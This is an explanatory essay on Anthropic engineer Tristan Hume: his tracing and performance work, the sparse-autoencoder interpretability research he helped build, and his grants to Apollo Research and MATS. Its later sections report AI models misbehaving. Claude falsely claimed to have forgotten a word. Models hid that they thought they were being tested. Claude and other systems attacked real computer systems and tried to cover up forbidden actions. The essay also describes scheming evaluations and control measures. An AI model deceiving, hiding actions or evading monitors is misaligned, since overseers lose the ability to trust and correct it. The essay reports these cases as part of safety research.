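# Tristan Hume on interpretability infrastructure and AI safety

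## Hume's career and his reasons for working on AI safety

Tristan Hume is a software engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. He joined in February 2022 from the trading firm Jane Street and worked first on interpretability research. He now runs a team that makes Anthropic's models train and run faster. He has kept a technical blog since 2012, supported grants to AI safety researchers outside Anthropic, and designed a test that the company uses to hire engineers.

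AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they act in ways their developers did not intend. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means finding ways to make a model's behaviour match what people want from it. The field also includes policy work.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes internally. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training rather than on rules written by hand, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers why a model gave a particular answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that researchers who could look inside a model might systematically block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and could find out what dangerous knowledge it contains. He also says that companies keep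 AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can fully set the limits on its behaviour.

Dictionary learning is one interpretability method. When a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a network stores more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. A feature here is a direction in the activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language. Dictionary learning breaks each activation down into a sum of a few features from a large learned set, usually using a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder.

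Performance engineering means making programs run faster on given hardware. At an AI company, the programs train and run models, and the hardware is mostly accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. A performance engineer can save a lot of time by changing when the chip fetches data and the order in which it does calculations, without altering the model's mathematics.

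### Waterloo, open-source work and Jane Street

Hume studied computer science at the University of Waterloo, where students in the co-op programme alternate study with six four-month jobs. He had finished seven internships by April 2017, some of them outside the programme. Hume (2017) wrote in *Things I've Learned Doing Internships* that the variety had completely changed his idea of what makes a job enjoyable. The résumé on his website lists three summers at the e-commerce company Shopify, a first stint at Jane Street in autumn 2016, and a summer at Google in 2017. At Google he worked on a data structure that lets several devices edit the same text offline and merge the changes later. In early 2018 he was at Cruise, a self-driving car company, where he built an internal system for training models and designed one that detected flares from rain on camera lenses. This gave him some machine-learning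 experience four years before he joined Anthropic, though most of his work was in other areas.

His best-known open-source project from those years is Syntect, a Rust library that colours source code according to its grammar. Two commercial products use it to parse terabytes of code a day. One of his odder projects copies a running Linux program onto a different computer. Another, a tool for adding custom songs to the virtual-reality game *Beat Saber*, reached more than 80,000 users.

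He worked full-time at Jane Street from August 2019 to 28 January 2022. His best-documented work there was on tracing, which means recording timestamped events as a program runs and laying them out on a timeline. The usual tool for finding slow code, a sampling profiler, interrupts a program about every 250 microseconds and records what the program is doing. This did not work for many of Jane Street's trading systems, which spend nearly all their time waiting for a network packet and then have to respond in far less than 250 microseconds. An engineer would be lucky to get a single sample of the code that mattered.

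Intel processors already had a possible remedy in Processor Trace, a feature that records the path a program takes through its code. The format is compact, with each yes-or-no branch taking one bit, and timings are accurate to around 30 nanoseconds. Hardly anyone used it, because it generates about a gigabyte of data per second and engineers had to read the output as enormous text dumps. In the summer of 2021 Hume wrote up a project for an intern, Chris Lambert, and together they built magic-trace. As Hume explains in Jane Street's *Magic-trace*, the processor writes continuously into a circular buffer, where new data overwrites old, until the program reaches a function the engineer has chosen. Magic-trace then saves roughly the last 10 milliseconds, reconstructs every function call in them and draws the calls on a timeline.

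Designing the trigger took Hume a day of reading. He wanted it to add no overhead when programs weren't being traced, so he used hardware breakpoints, a processor feature that raises a signal when execution reaches a given memory address. He conceded that a more conventional design would have been easier for colleagues to maintain, and attributed his preference to a habit of asking himself, "could I obliterate this problem by being willing to do cursed things?" Processor Trace slowed every program of the firm's that he benchmarked by less than 10%, and usually by less than 5%. Engineers soon used the tool to find a patch that had made a trading system 100 nanoseconds slower.

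Hume published this account on 11 January 2022, about a month after colleagues started using magic-trace and seventeen days before he left.

### From interpretability to performance at Anthropic

He started at Anthropic on 7 February 2022. Hume now runs a performance optimization team, according to his homepage. *Who we'd like as regrantors*, a 2026 list from the charitable grants platform Manifund, names him as that team's lead, and Anthropic called him "a lead" in January 2026, when it published an essay about the hiring test. His résumé and Manifund profile are out of date. The résumé gives his current job as "language model interpretability research and tools", and the profile lists him under "Interpretability at Anthropic".

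That essay also helps to date the change. Hume writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that in November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train and launch Claude 3 Opus. It had secured new clusters of accelerators but had too few performance engineers for them, so he posted on Twitter asking people to get in touch. On 2 December, he wrote in a long blog post, *All my favorite tracing tools* (2023), that he led the performance optimization team, which then had about five specialists. He must have moved between February 2022 and November 2023. His blog does not narrow the range much further. In January 2023, he remarked in *Production Twitter on One Machine* (2023) that he generally worked with much bigger language models than the one he was costing, which fits either job.

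Hume brought his methods from Jane Street to Anthropic. To find the cause of rare delays in Anthropic's networking code, he attached small programs to the Linux kernel that recorded every packet, a million a second, with no noticeable slowdown. To match the packets with events inside a Python program, he had the program make system calls with deliberately invalid arguments, so that they failed immediately, and traced the failures as markers. Each marker took about 700 nanoseconds.

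In December 2023, Hume told prospective recruits that two accelerators, TPUs and Trainium, were simpler than other chips, and that optimizing for them resembled a puzzle of counting clock cycles. He planned to do much of the work with compiler-like steps that would automatically rewrite a model's program, dividing the computation between machines, within each machine and within each chip. His team also ran experiments with Anthropic's machine-learning researchers to find model designs that learned well and suited the hardware, which gave the team some influence over what the company trained as well as how quickly.

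### His stated reasons

Hume explains why he does performance work at Anthropic in the last paragraphs of *All my favorite tracing tools*, which he wrote almost two years after joining. These paragraphs are part of a recruiting pitch, and they do not mention his decision to leave Jane Street.

Hume began with the pace of progress, writing that AI "is still missing a lot" but "progress is incredibly fast". He found it hard to rule out AI becoming as good as people at nearly all jobs in the coming decade, which would be "the biggest event in history". Not ruling it out is weaker than forecasting it, and he attached no probability to it. He does give numbers when he thinks he can. Eleven months earlier, he had designed, for fun, a version of Twitter that would run on a single computer, and he was 80% confident that no Twitter performance engineer could talk him out of its central estimate.

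His next reason is that he thought Anthropic had an unusual number of people who had joined because they cared about AI going well, and the best alignment, interpretability and AI policy teams in the world. He had worked alongside one of those teams, but the rest is an insider's opinion in a job advertisement, and he doesn't compare Anthropic with other laboratories.

Hume wrote that he works on performance because "it's the best way to leverage my comparative advantage" in support of everyone else's efforts. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, a person should do the work at which they are strongest relative to the alternatives, even if other work looks closer to the goal. By his account, almost nobody knew the new accelerators, and people with his background could learn them. By this reasoning, an engineer who cares about safety need not do safety research, as long as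 their engineering makes other people's research more effective.

Hume mentions another link between faster chips and safety only in passing. He wrote that each performance specialist made an "immense contribution" to giving Anthropic models with interesting capabilities for its alignment researchers and policy staff. He seems to think that alignment researchers learn most from models that can already do the things that worry them, and that a laboratory without such models has less to study and less to show governments.

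He writes only of AI "going well for the world" and names no particular danger, such as misuse or loss of control. His case also depends on whether AI "keeps up this pace". It did in his own area of work, where by January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had matched the strongest applicants on his timed hiring test. He also mentioned a simpler attraction, inviting readers to come and do "fun low-level optimization".

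### The dispute over speeding up a safety-minded laboratory

Hume's job places him in a long-running dispute among people who worry about AI risk. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* attributes predictable improvement in AI to training data, computation and better algorithms, and describes how some of the company's founders came to see the total budget for computation as perhaps the most important of these. The computation used for the largest models was then growing tenfold a year. An engineer who gets twice as much useful work out of the same chips in effect doubles that budget, which at that rate equals about three and a half months of growth. Performance engineering therefore advances a model's capabilities about as directly as buying more chips does.

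Critics within the AI safety community think that people with Hume's concerns should not do this. They mainly argue that a company that presents itself as the safe alternative, and then competes to build the most capable models, spurs its rivals on and leaves everyone fewer years to solve the safety problems. One critic holds that Anthropic's founding as a competitor did too much damage for any later good work to make up for, and that what the company did afterwards was less harmful but still made matters worse. The critic also sees no safety result from Anthropic big enough to justify the speed-up, and doubts that anyone can control a human-level AI well enough for it to stay safe.

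Other critics question the staff's reasoning. They say that dozens of people at Anthropic do capabilities work they would refuse to do at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because these employees believe the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. That belief depends on trusting Anthropic, and the critics do not trust it. They accuse its leaders of breaking or quietly dropping safety commitments and of lobbying against strong regulation, and they point out that OpenAI once attracted idealistic recruits with its nonprofit structure. Even a harsh critic can grant that some of Anthropic's safety research is very useful, but the objection then applies more strongly to colleagues who make the models more capable.

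Joe Carlsmith has defended working at a frontier laboratory against such criticism. He left Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He argues, with explicit uncertainty, that a job inside a frontier laboratory may be his best way to improve AI safety. He agrees with much of what the critics say, regards the risk to humanity's existence as substantial, and supports restraint in building more capable systems. But he rejects the conclusion that someone with those beliefs should not work at one of these laboratories. His reply only partly covers Hume's case, because a reader could find work on a model's behavior entirely defensible and still object to work that makes the next model arrive sooner.

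Advice from Nick Joseph, also of Anthropic, applies more closely to Hume's kind of job. In the interview *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task*, he tells people considering capabilities work to ask a laboratory's staff how that work leads to a better outcome, then to ask its safety team and outside researchers the same question, and to look at its track record and governance. Someone who follows this advice could decide against Anthropic as easily as for it. The critics have in effect examined Anthropic's track record and governance and reached a hostile verdict.

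Money complicates any insider's answer. In the LessWrong comments on Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, one reader hoped he would take no equity in the company, because it might become important for him to have visibly as few conflicts of interest as possible. The same worry applies to any employee whose wealth rises with a laboratory's success.

None of these people was writing about Hume, but in December 2023 he had already briefly answered the question that Joseph recommends. He argued that faster training gives Anthropic more capable models, which give its alignment and policy teams something to work with. He did not address the critics' point about time. His argument holds only if what Anthropic's safety staff learn from a stronger model is worth more than the months of preparation that everyone else loses because of the same engineering. That depends largely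 on whether rival laboratories would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, which Hume does not discuss.

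## Building the tools for dictionary-learning research

Superposition was a central obstacle for Anthropic's interpretability team when Hume joined it, and he co-authored three papers on the team's attempts to understand or get around the problem. For *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), the team changed the rule that converts a neuron's input into its output, so that features would line up with single neurons. More neurons became interpretable, but others may have become harder to interpret. For *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the team trained very small networks and found that superposition can arise without special design when each feature is absent from most of the training data. For *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), it trained the same kind of network many times on small datasets, and the networks memorized individual examples instead of learning general features.

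*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) credits Hume, Adly Templeton, Trenton Bricken and Tom Henighan with building and maintaining the basic framework for the team's dictionary-learning work. Hume led an early version of the project before handing it over to Henighan. He was also one of several people who tried traditional dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders on toy problems and on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. Much of that effort went into finding a measurement that would show whether dictionary learning had succeeded.

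Hume's documented contribution is the groundwork, and colleagues did most of the later work. Bricken wrote the first sparse autoencoder and argued for the approach, then worked out the training methods with Templeton. Templeton, with Bricken and Tom Conerly, did the engineering that scaled the experiments to large amounts of text.

Hume described that stage in a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, replying to outsiders who had published similar work. He wrote that Anthropic was concentrating on making the technique more robust and extending it to real datasets. He liked the outsiders' more sophisticated artificial test data, because Anthropic had only tried artificial features that were uncorrelated and equally common. In real text, features are often correlated, and some are much more common than others. Mentions of Paris tend to come with mentions of France,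 and both are far more common than mentions of most villages. A method could therefore pass Anthropic's early tests and still fail on a language model. The team never found a measurement it fully trusted, and in October 2023 still described itself as "wandering in the dark" to some extent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The team had first hoped to train models without superposition. Brian Chen produced networks in which usually only one neuron was active at a time, and found that a single neuron still responded to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, is ¾ ln 3, or about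 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. The model predicts better when its neuron responds to two features, so training tends to produce neurons that respond to more than one. The team concluded that it would have to take ordinary models and separate the features in their activations after training.

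A sparse autoencoder does this in two steps. The encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and calculates a strength for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than n. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from those strengths alone. In simplified notation:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + a)

y = Df + b

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, a and b are learned lists of constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The list f holds the feature strengths, and y is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one feature's direction. If only two features are active, with strengths 2 and 0.5, then y is b plus twice the first feature's direction plus half the second's.

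Training adjusts E, D, a and b to reduce the following loss, averaged over all the activations:

L = ‖x − y‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty equal to the total strength of the features times λ, a constant the researchers choose. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with enough features could copy its input almost perfectly using directions that mean nothing to a person. Activating a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ times the feature's strength, so most features stay at zero for any given piece of text.

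The autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction. The 2023 team prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

Some features also stop activating entirely during training, and the team calls these dead. To fix this, Bricken and Templeton paused at set points, found the features that had not activated for 12,500 steps, and pointed them at activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

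The team tested this on about the simplest language model that nobody could yet explain, which had a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The learned features were much more specific, and included ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. They were also more consistent across models. When the team trained a second model from a different random start, the typical feature had a counterpart in it with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

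Neel Nanda, an outside researcher the team had invited to comment, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and found that the core results seemed to hold. But more than half of Nanda's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000 (a token is a word or part of a word), and nearly all of these rare features detected the same uninterpretable direction.

### Why scale made it an engineering problem

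Even this tiny model needed a lot of data. The team ran it on 40 million passages of text and kept the activations for 250 tokens from each, which makes 10 billion. Training used just over 8 billion of them, in a million steps of 8,192. Each activation was a list of 512 numbers. If each number takes 2 bytes, a common format for neural-network data, then 8 billion activations occupy

8,000,000,000 × 512 × 2 bytes ≈ 8.2 terabytes.

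That is more than most servers can hold in memory. For a model with activations 4,096 numbers long, the same quantity would take about 66 terabytes.

The order of the data also matters. A model produces activations passage by passage, and neighbouring tokens share a language, a subject and often a sentence. If the autoencoder trained on them in that order, each step would pull its weights towards one document, while features for everything else stayed inactive. Bricken and colleagues found that using too many tokens from each passage was one factor in how many features died. They therefore shuffled the activations so that every training step drew on many passages.

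Shuffling is easy when the data fits in memory. For larger datasets, reading activations from disk one at a time in random order is very slow, because storage is much faster at long continuous reads than at billions of small ones. The standard solution takes two passes. The first pass reads the activations in their original order and appends each one to a randomly chosen file out of, say, 1,000, so each file ends up with about 8 gigabytes from all over the dataset. The second pass loads one file at a time into memory, shuffles it thoroughly and writes it back. Reading the files one after another then gives a properly random order. The two passes read and write every activation twice, for about 33 terabytes of traffic in all.

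The autoencoder itself becomes harder to train with larger models. The 2023 team calculated that for a layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary 100 times as wide, the encoder and decoder would need 10 billion weights each. The team thought that training such an autoencoder might cost more than training the original model. It concluded that much of the field's agenda would now depend on "succeeding at a difficult engineering and scaling problem". Such a problem suited a company like Anthropic and someone with Hume's background, although he had moved to performance work by the end of 2023.

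The team made scaling a major priority for the next eight months. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Hume is one of the paper's 26 authors. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 features. Anthropic kept the model's size secret, but for an assumed width of 4,096 the encoder and decoder together would need

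33,554,432 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 275 billion weights.

At 2 bytes each, the weights alone would take up 550 gigabytes, and training also needs memory for running averages that are usually at least as large as the weights. Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator at the time, has 80 gigabytes of memory. *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Anthropic's researchers outgrew the single GPU that had been enough for their earlier autoencoders and had to decide how to divide the parameters among several.

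The autoencoder's mathematics makes it natural to give each accelerator its own share of the features. Every accelerator receives the whole activation x, calculates the strengths of its own features and multiplies them by its own directions to produce a partial reconstruction. The accelerators add their partial reconstructions together to get y, and each one then uses the total error to correct its own weights. They exchange only lists of numbers as long as the original activation, rather than the millions of feature strengths. But they must do this at every step, so a slow network connection would leave expensive chips waiting.

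The team also considered how to divide compute between a larger dictionary and longer training. The compute required is roughly proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. The researchers trained many smaller autoencoders and found that the lowest achievable loss fell predictably as compute increased. They used this trend to choose the length of the largest run.

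Engineering did not eliminate dead features, which were not active on any of 10 million sample tokens. At the end of training, they made up 65% of the largest dictionary and 2% of the smallest, which had about a million features. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but therefore had only about 11 times as many working features.

Researchers can't use millions of features until they can look at them. For the 2023 paper, Chen built an interface that showed the passages on which each feature was most active and the next words it made more likely. The team searched 100 million tokens of text to fill the interface, and Bricken and Templeton wrote the tools that collected the data. Researchers could then guess what a feature represented from its top examples and check that guess against weaker ones, which often show that the guess is too broad or too narrow.

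### Whether it was worth building

This was a large bet for a small field. Anthropic (2024) estimated in April that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms. Its own team had 17 people.

The results from Claude 3 Sonnet were the best argument for this work. Templeton and colleagues found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for brain science, and others that might matter for safety, such as deception, flattery and flaws in computer code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, though the autoencoder had trained only on text. The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and when the researchers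 set that feature to twice its normal maximum, Claude revealed the word and said it could not forget. The team warned against reading too much into such features, since a model can represent lying without being inclined to lie.

One criticism was that the dictionaries left out too much. In the Sonnet experiments, the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers cannot find out what the model does with the missing part by studying the features. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, expressed this kind of gap in terms of training computation. If researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq thought that many people missed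 this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team then compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, which need less compute, on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe is a single direction in the raw activations that researchers fit to labelled examples. In a March 2025 post on negative results, the team reported that probes performed almost perfectly, even on jailbreak attempts and other messages unlike anything in the training examples. A detector that used about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training examples but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar messages. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

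That December the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving particular safety problems directly. Nanda, who had replicated Anthropic's first results, was by then leading the DeepMind team. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, he discussed research on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Methods that aimed at near-complete understanding had been useless for this research, but researchers got results by taking a single pair of prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

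Anthropic had tried much the same shortcut on Claude 3 Sonnet, with the opposite result. Its researchers could not interpret the directions they got by subtracting activations, and in most cases could not use them to steer the model, even where a dictionary feature worked. They also pointed out that a probe can find only what someone has thought to look for, and nobody had predicted the internal-conflict feature. DeepMind's test does not refute this, because its researchers knew from the start that they were looking for harmful intent. It does show that a simple probe can outperform a very expensive dictionary when the danger is already known and there are examples of it, as in much everyday safety work.

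Anthropic continued to build on learned features with two papers on circuit tracing, published in March 2025. The method uses a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to map how features influence one another between a prompt and an answer. The researchers said that the maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Open tools followed two months later, and the Anthropic researcher Emmanuel Ameisen demonstrated them in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*. They included a notebook for running the method and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring the maps. Outside researchers could now check the method themselves, and the interpretability company Goodfire tried it on a mechanism that was already well understood. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* lists 27 authors for the main methods paper, and Hume is not among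 them.

In 2026, Cammarata raised a more basic challenge in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers, himself included, had misread the original evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron responses he classified have one main job, sometimes with related offshoots, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, the median neuron in the one-layer model studied by Anthropic's team had scored zero on the team's 14-point scale. If Cammarata is right about large models, researchers could study neurons directly, without a second network to untangle them. He calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how far he looks into a neuron's weaker responses.

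Meanwhile, Anthropic had developed a tool whose output is easier to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, still compressed an activation and rebuilt it, but used ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of a language model describes the activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct it from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced the method, said sparse autoencoders had taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves". Sparse autoencoders are still in use, and in June Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new variant and called them "a valuable tool".

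The team's aim has changed more than its tools. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, which was the goal when Hume helped to build the framework. Over the past year, they had shifted to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

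One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way, so people who read only a model's written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

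## The grants he supported through Manifund

In the summer of 2023, while Anthropic's interpretability team was working towards its first dictionary-learning paper, Hume was funding AI safety researchers outside the company as a regrantor for Manifund. A regrantor receives a budget from a donor and decides which projects to spend it on.

### How regranting worked

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, tried regranting on a large scale in 2022 and found it promising. FTX collapsed that November, and applicants to the remaining funders faced especially long waits. In May 2023 Manifund met an anonymous donor who liked the Future Fund's approach and contributed $1.5 million to repeat it. Manifund added smaller sums from other funders and launched a six-month programme with 14 regrantors, whose budgets ranged from $50,000 to $400,000.

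Regrantors, who were unpaid, typically talked to a researcher, chose an amount and published an explanation. Manifund then checked that the grant was genuine, legal and in keeping with its mission, and expected the whole process to take less than two weeks. It could veto any grant but promised to "strongly defer to regrantors' judgement". Names, amounts and explanations were public, so anyone could assess a regrantor's record.

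The argument for this arrangement is that a specialist often knows things about a researcher that a foundation's staff would struggle to find out, and can decide faster than a committee. The drawback is that specialists mostly know people in their own circles. Some readers of the announcement complained about this, and Manifund agreed that its first group leaned heavily towards the San Francisco Bay Area and had too few people in Britain.

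Hume probably had one of the five large budgets, since he directed about $150,000 to a single programme and the small budgets were only about $50,000. The large budgets came from a pool of $1.4 million and averaged $280,000, with a maximum of about $400,000. The anonymous donor had nominated all five large regrantors, which suggests that Hume owed his place to the donor rather than to Manifund's staff.

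Manifund's accounts of its regranting programme connect Hume with two grants, one to Apollo Research and one to a training programme called MATS. In its review of 2023, Manifund was disappointed that most of the large regrantors had made few grants. It concluded that they were busy and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. The exception was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who made nine.

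### Why he backed Apollo Research

Apollo had launched in London that May with eight people. It planned to test AI models' behaviour and examine their internal workings to learn whether they are safe, and in particular whether they deceive their users. Several regrantors were independently keen on it. Hume, Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, who ran a trading firm, coordinated a joint grant of about $310,000, the largest Manifund had made.

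Hume explained his support by first citing the founders' track record and research agenda. He wrote that Marius Hobbhahn and Lee Sharkey, two of the founders, had published work that "significantly contributed to Anthropic's work on dictionary learning". He had met them both and trusted them to do a good job.

He didn't name the work. Sharkey's was probably an interim report that he, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted online in December 2022. They built artificial data from known features, some correlated and some much rarer than others, and showed that a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. Hume had praised this kind of test data in his comment on LessWrong. Hobbhahn's contribution is harder to identify. The most likely candidate is a pair of posts from early 2023 that extended the experiments in the Anthropic team's work on memorization, which Hume had co-authored, though the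 posts are about superposition rather than dictionary learning itself.

Hume was in a good position to judge this influence because he had worked on the team. But he described it while recommending a grant, and he didn't explain what Anthropic had done differently as a result.

His next reason was that he was "very much a fan" of evaluations and thought the area had room for many more people. Some evaluations measure dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. Others measure alignment by giving a model a chance to misbehave and recording what it does.

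Hume also thought that researchers outside major labs could make useful progress in Apollo's areas without much compute. This has proved truer of evaluations than of dictionary learning. An evaluator only has to run a finished model, whereas within a year Anthropic was training dictionaries with tens of millions of features. Even so, Apollo listed compute and salaries as its biggest costs, and an outside group can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it.

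His last reason was that Apollo could hire capable people in London who would have trouble getting a US visa and whose talents were going to waste. Apollo similarly said that many good researchers across AI safety could not find a job or moved from one short grant to the next.

### Whether Apollo needed the money

Apollo already had about $2 million. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a $1,535,480 grant in June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $500,000. Smaller funders had added less than $200,000. Regranting was supposed to find projects that other funders had missed, so it was reasonable to ask why Apollo should get more.

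Apollo answered on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page that it had enough money to pay its existing team for about a year, but not to hire everyone it could put to work. It was asking for money for three posts that no other funder had covered. It said that because it was popular, several funders had assumed someone else would fill the gap. Apollo thought it could productively spend $5–7 million in its first year.

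Apollo budgeted about $200,000 a year for each person, including compute, office space and other overheads. At that rate, the $310,000 grant would cover about half the cost of the three posts for a year. It was about an eighth of the money Apollo had raised by then. The grant was large for Manifund and useful to Apollo, but Apollo would have existed without it.

Apollo also responded to other reservations without naming who held them. Some people complained that it cost more per person than independent researchers. Apollo replied that those researchers' applications usually left out costs such as pensions, insurance and visas, and that it was cheaper than other AI safety laboratories. Some feared that it might speed up AI development. Apollo pointed out that it trained no models, so changing direction would take a lot of effort, and that it limited what it published. Others thought it was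 growing too fast. Apollo replied that it could postpone a round of hiring, but could not make up for lost time quickly because each round took about three months.

Manifund's figures for the grant vary because more money arrived later. Manifund lists four initial payments of $200,000, $100,000, $9,999 and $250, totaling $310,249. Four later payments of $160, $15,000, $4,000 and $10,000 bring the total to $339,409. In 2026 Manifund credited Hume, Hubinger and Abramovitch with $335,000 between August and December 2023. The five largest payments add up to $334,999, which is close to that figure, but the $10,000 payment seems to have arrived around the end of 2024, after that period. The list of payments omits donors' names, so it doesn't show how much Hume directed.

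### What became of Apollo

Hume's bet on evaluations did well. Apollo Research built the first empirical tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. It also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release, and by 2026 it had about 40 people. In a job posting with a January 2026 deadline, Apollo sought an engineer to test the major laboratories' models every couple of weeks.

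Manifund's 2026 review put the return on the grant at roughly tenfold, treating the grant as an early investment in a start-up that later backers valued much more highly. It based this on an estimate that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 in the first investment round for its public benefit corporation, a company with a social mission written into its charter. This is some evidence that the regrantors recognized a promising organisation early. It is much weaker evidence about safety, since investors may pay for commercial prospects, and it doesn't show how much Apollo would have grown without the grant. Other funders also supported Apollo. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* records a later grant of $2,178,700.

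Manifund calls the grant "less exciting" than some of its others, because the $2 million came first. It prefers to cite Timaeus, an interpretability group that received its first funding, $143,000, from four regrantors, including Hubinger and Abramovitch. By the same kind of calculation, that money grew 53-fold. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund's Jesse Richardson looked for young projects that needed money quickly, that Open Philanthropy might overlook and that a regrantor was unusually well placed to judge. Apollo was young, and Hume and Hubinger knew its field from working in it, but Open Philanthropy had not overlooked it. The Apollo grant was not among the three that Richardson singled out for praise.

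Apollo's interpretability research had more mixed results. From the start, Apollo doubted that existing methods could handle the most advanced models, so it ran interpretability and behavioural testing separately and hoped to combine them later. Its interpretability work produced the Local Interaction Basis, a 2024 method listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Apollo Research (org)* page, with Lucius Bushnaq as first author and Hobbhahn as a co-author. The method rewrites a network's activations so that the features that matter to the computation stand out and each interacts with only a few others. It helped with small networks but brought little improvement on language models. Hume had backed Apollo partly for its founders' help with dictionary learning, and Apollo later employed Bushnaq, one of the sharper critics of dictionary learning.

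Apollo remained influential in interpretability for a while. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) surveyed what the field had yet to solve, with contributions from six Apollo researchers, three from Anthropic and many others. But a month earlier Apollo Research (2024) had announced that from about the second quarter of 2025 it would shift its focus to evaluating "control" measures, which are safeguards meant to limit the harm a model can do even if it is scheming competently. Sharkey moved to Goodfire in 2025 and continued his research there. Apollo's work on both evaluations and interpretability had attracted Hume. Evaluations became its main business, while the interpretability research closest to his own experience largely continued elsewhere.

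### MATS and later grants

MATS is a programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors and gives them housing, an office and seminars. Hume directed $150,000 to it, of the roughly $190,000 it raised through Manifund in 2023. He wrote that he had visited and been impressed by the people he met. He gave the example of Hobbhahn, whose interpretability research at MATS "helped inform the Anthropic interpretability team's strategy" before he co-founded Apollo.

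The effect of this grant is easier to estimate. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, reported on Manifund that donations had paid for 8.5 additional participants in the winter of 2023–24, at $22,400 each. That comes to about $190,000, and Hume's part would cover between six and seven people. These figures don't show what those people went on to do, and one successful graduate whom Hume already knew is weak evidence about the average participant.

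MATS acknowledged that there might not be enough jobs or funding for everyone it trained. Apollo already described a surplus of capable people without stable work, and training more would add to it unless organisations like Apollo could hire them. Hume's two grants complemented each other because one paid for training and the other for jobs.

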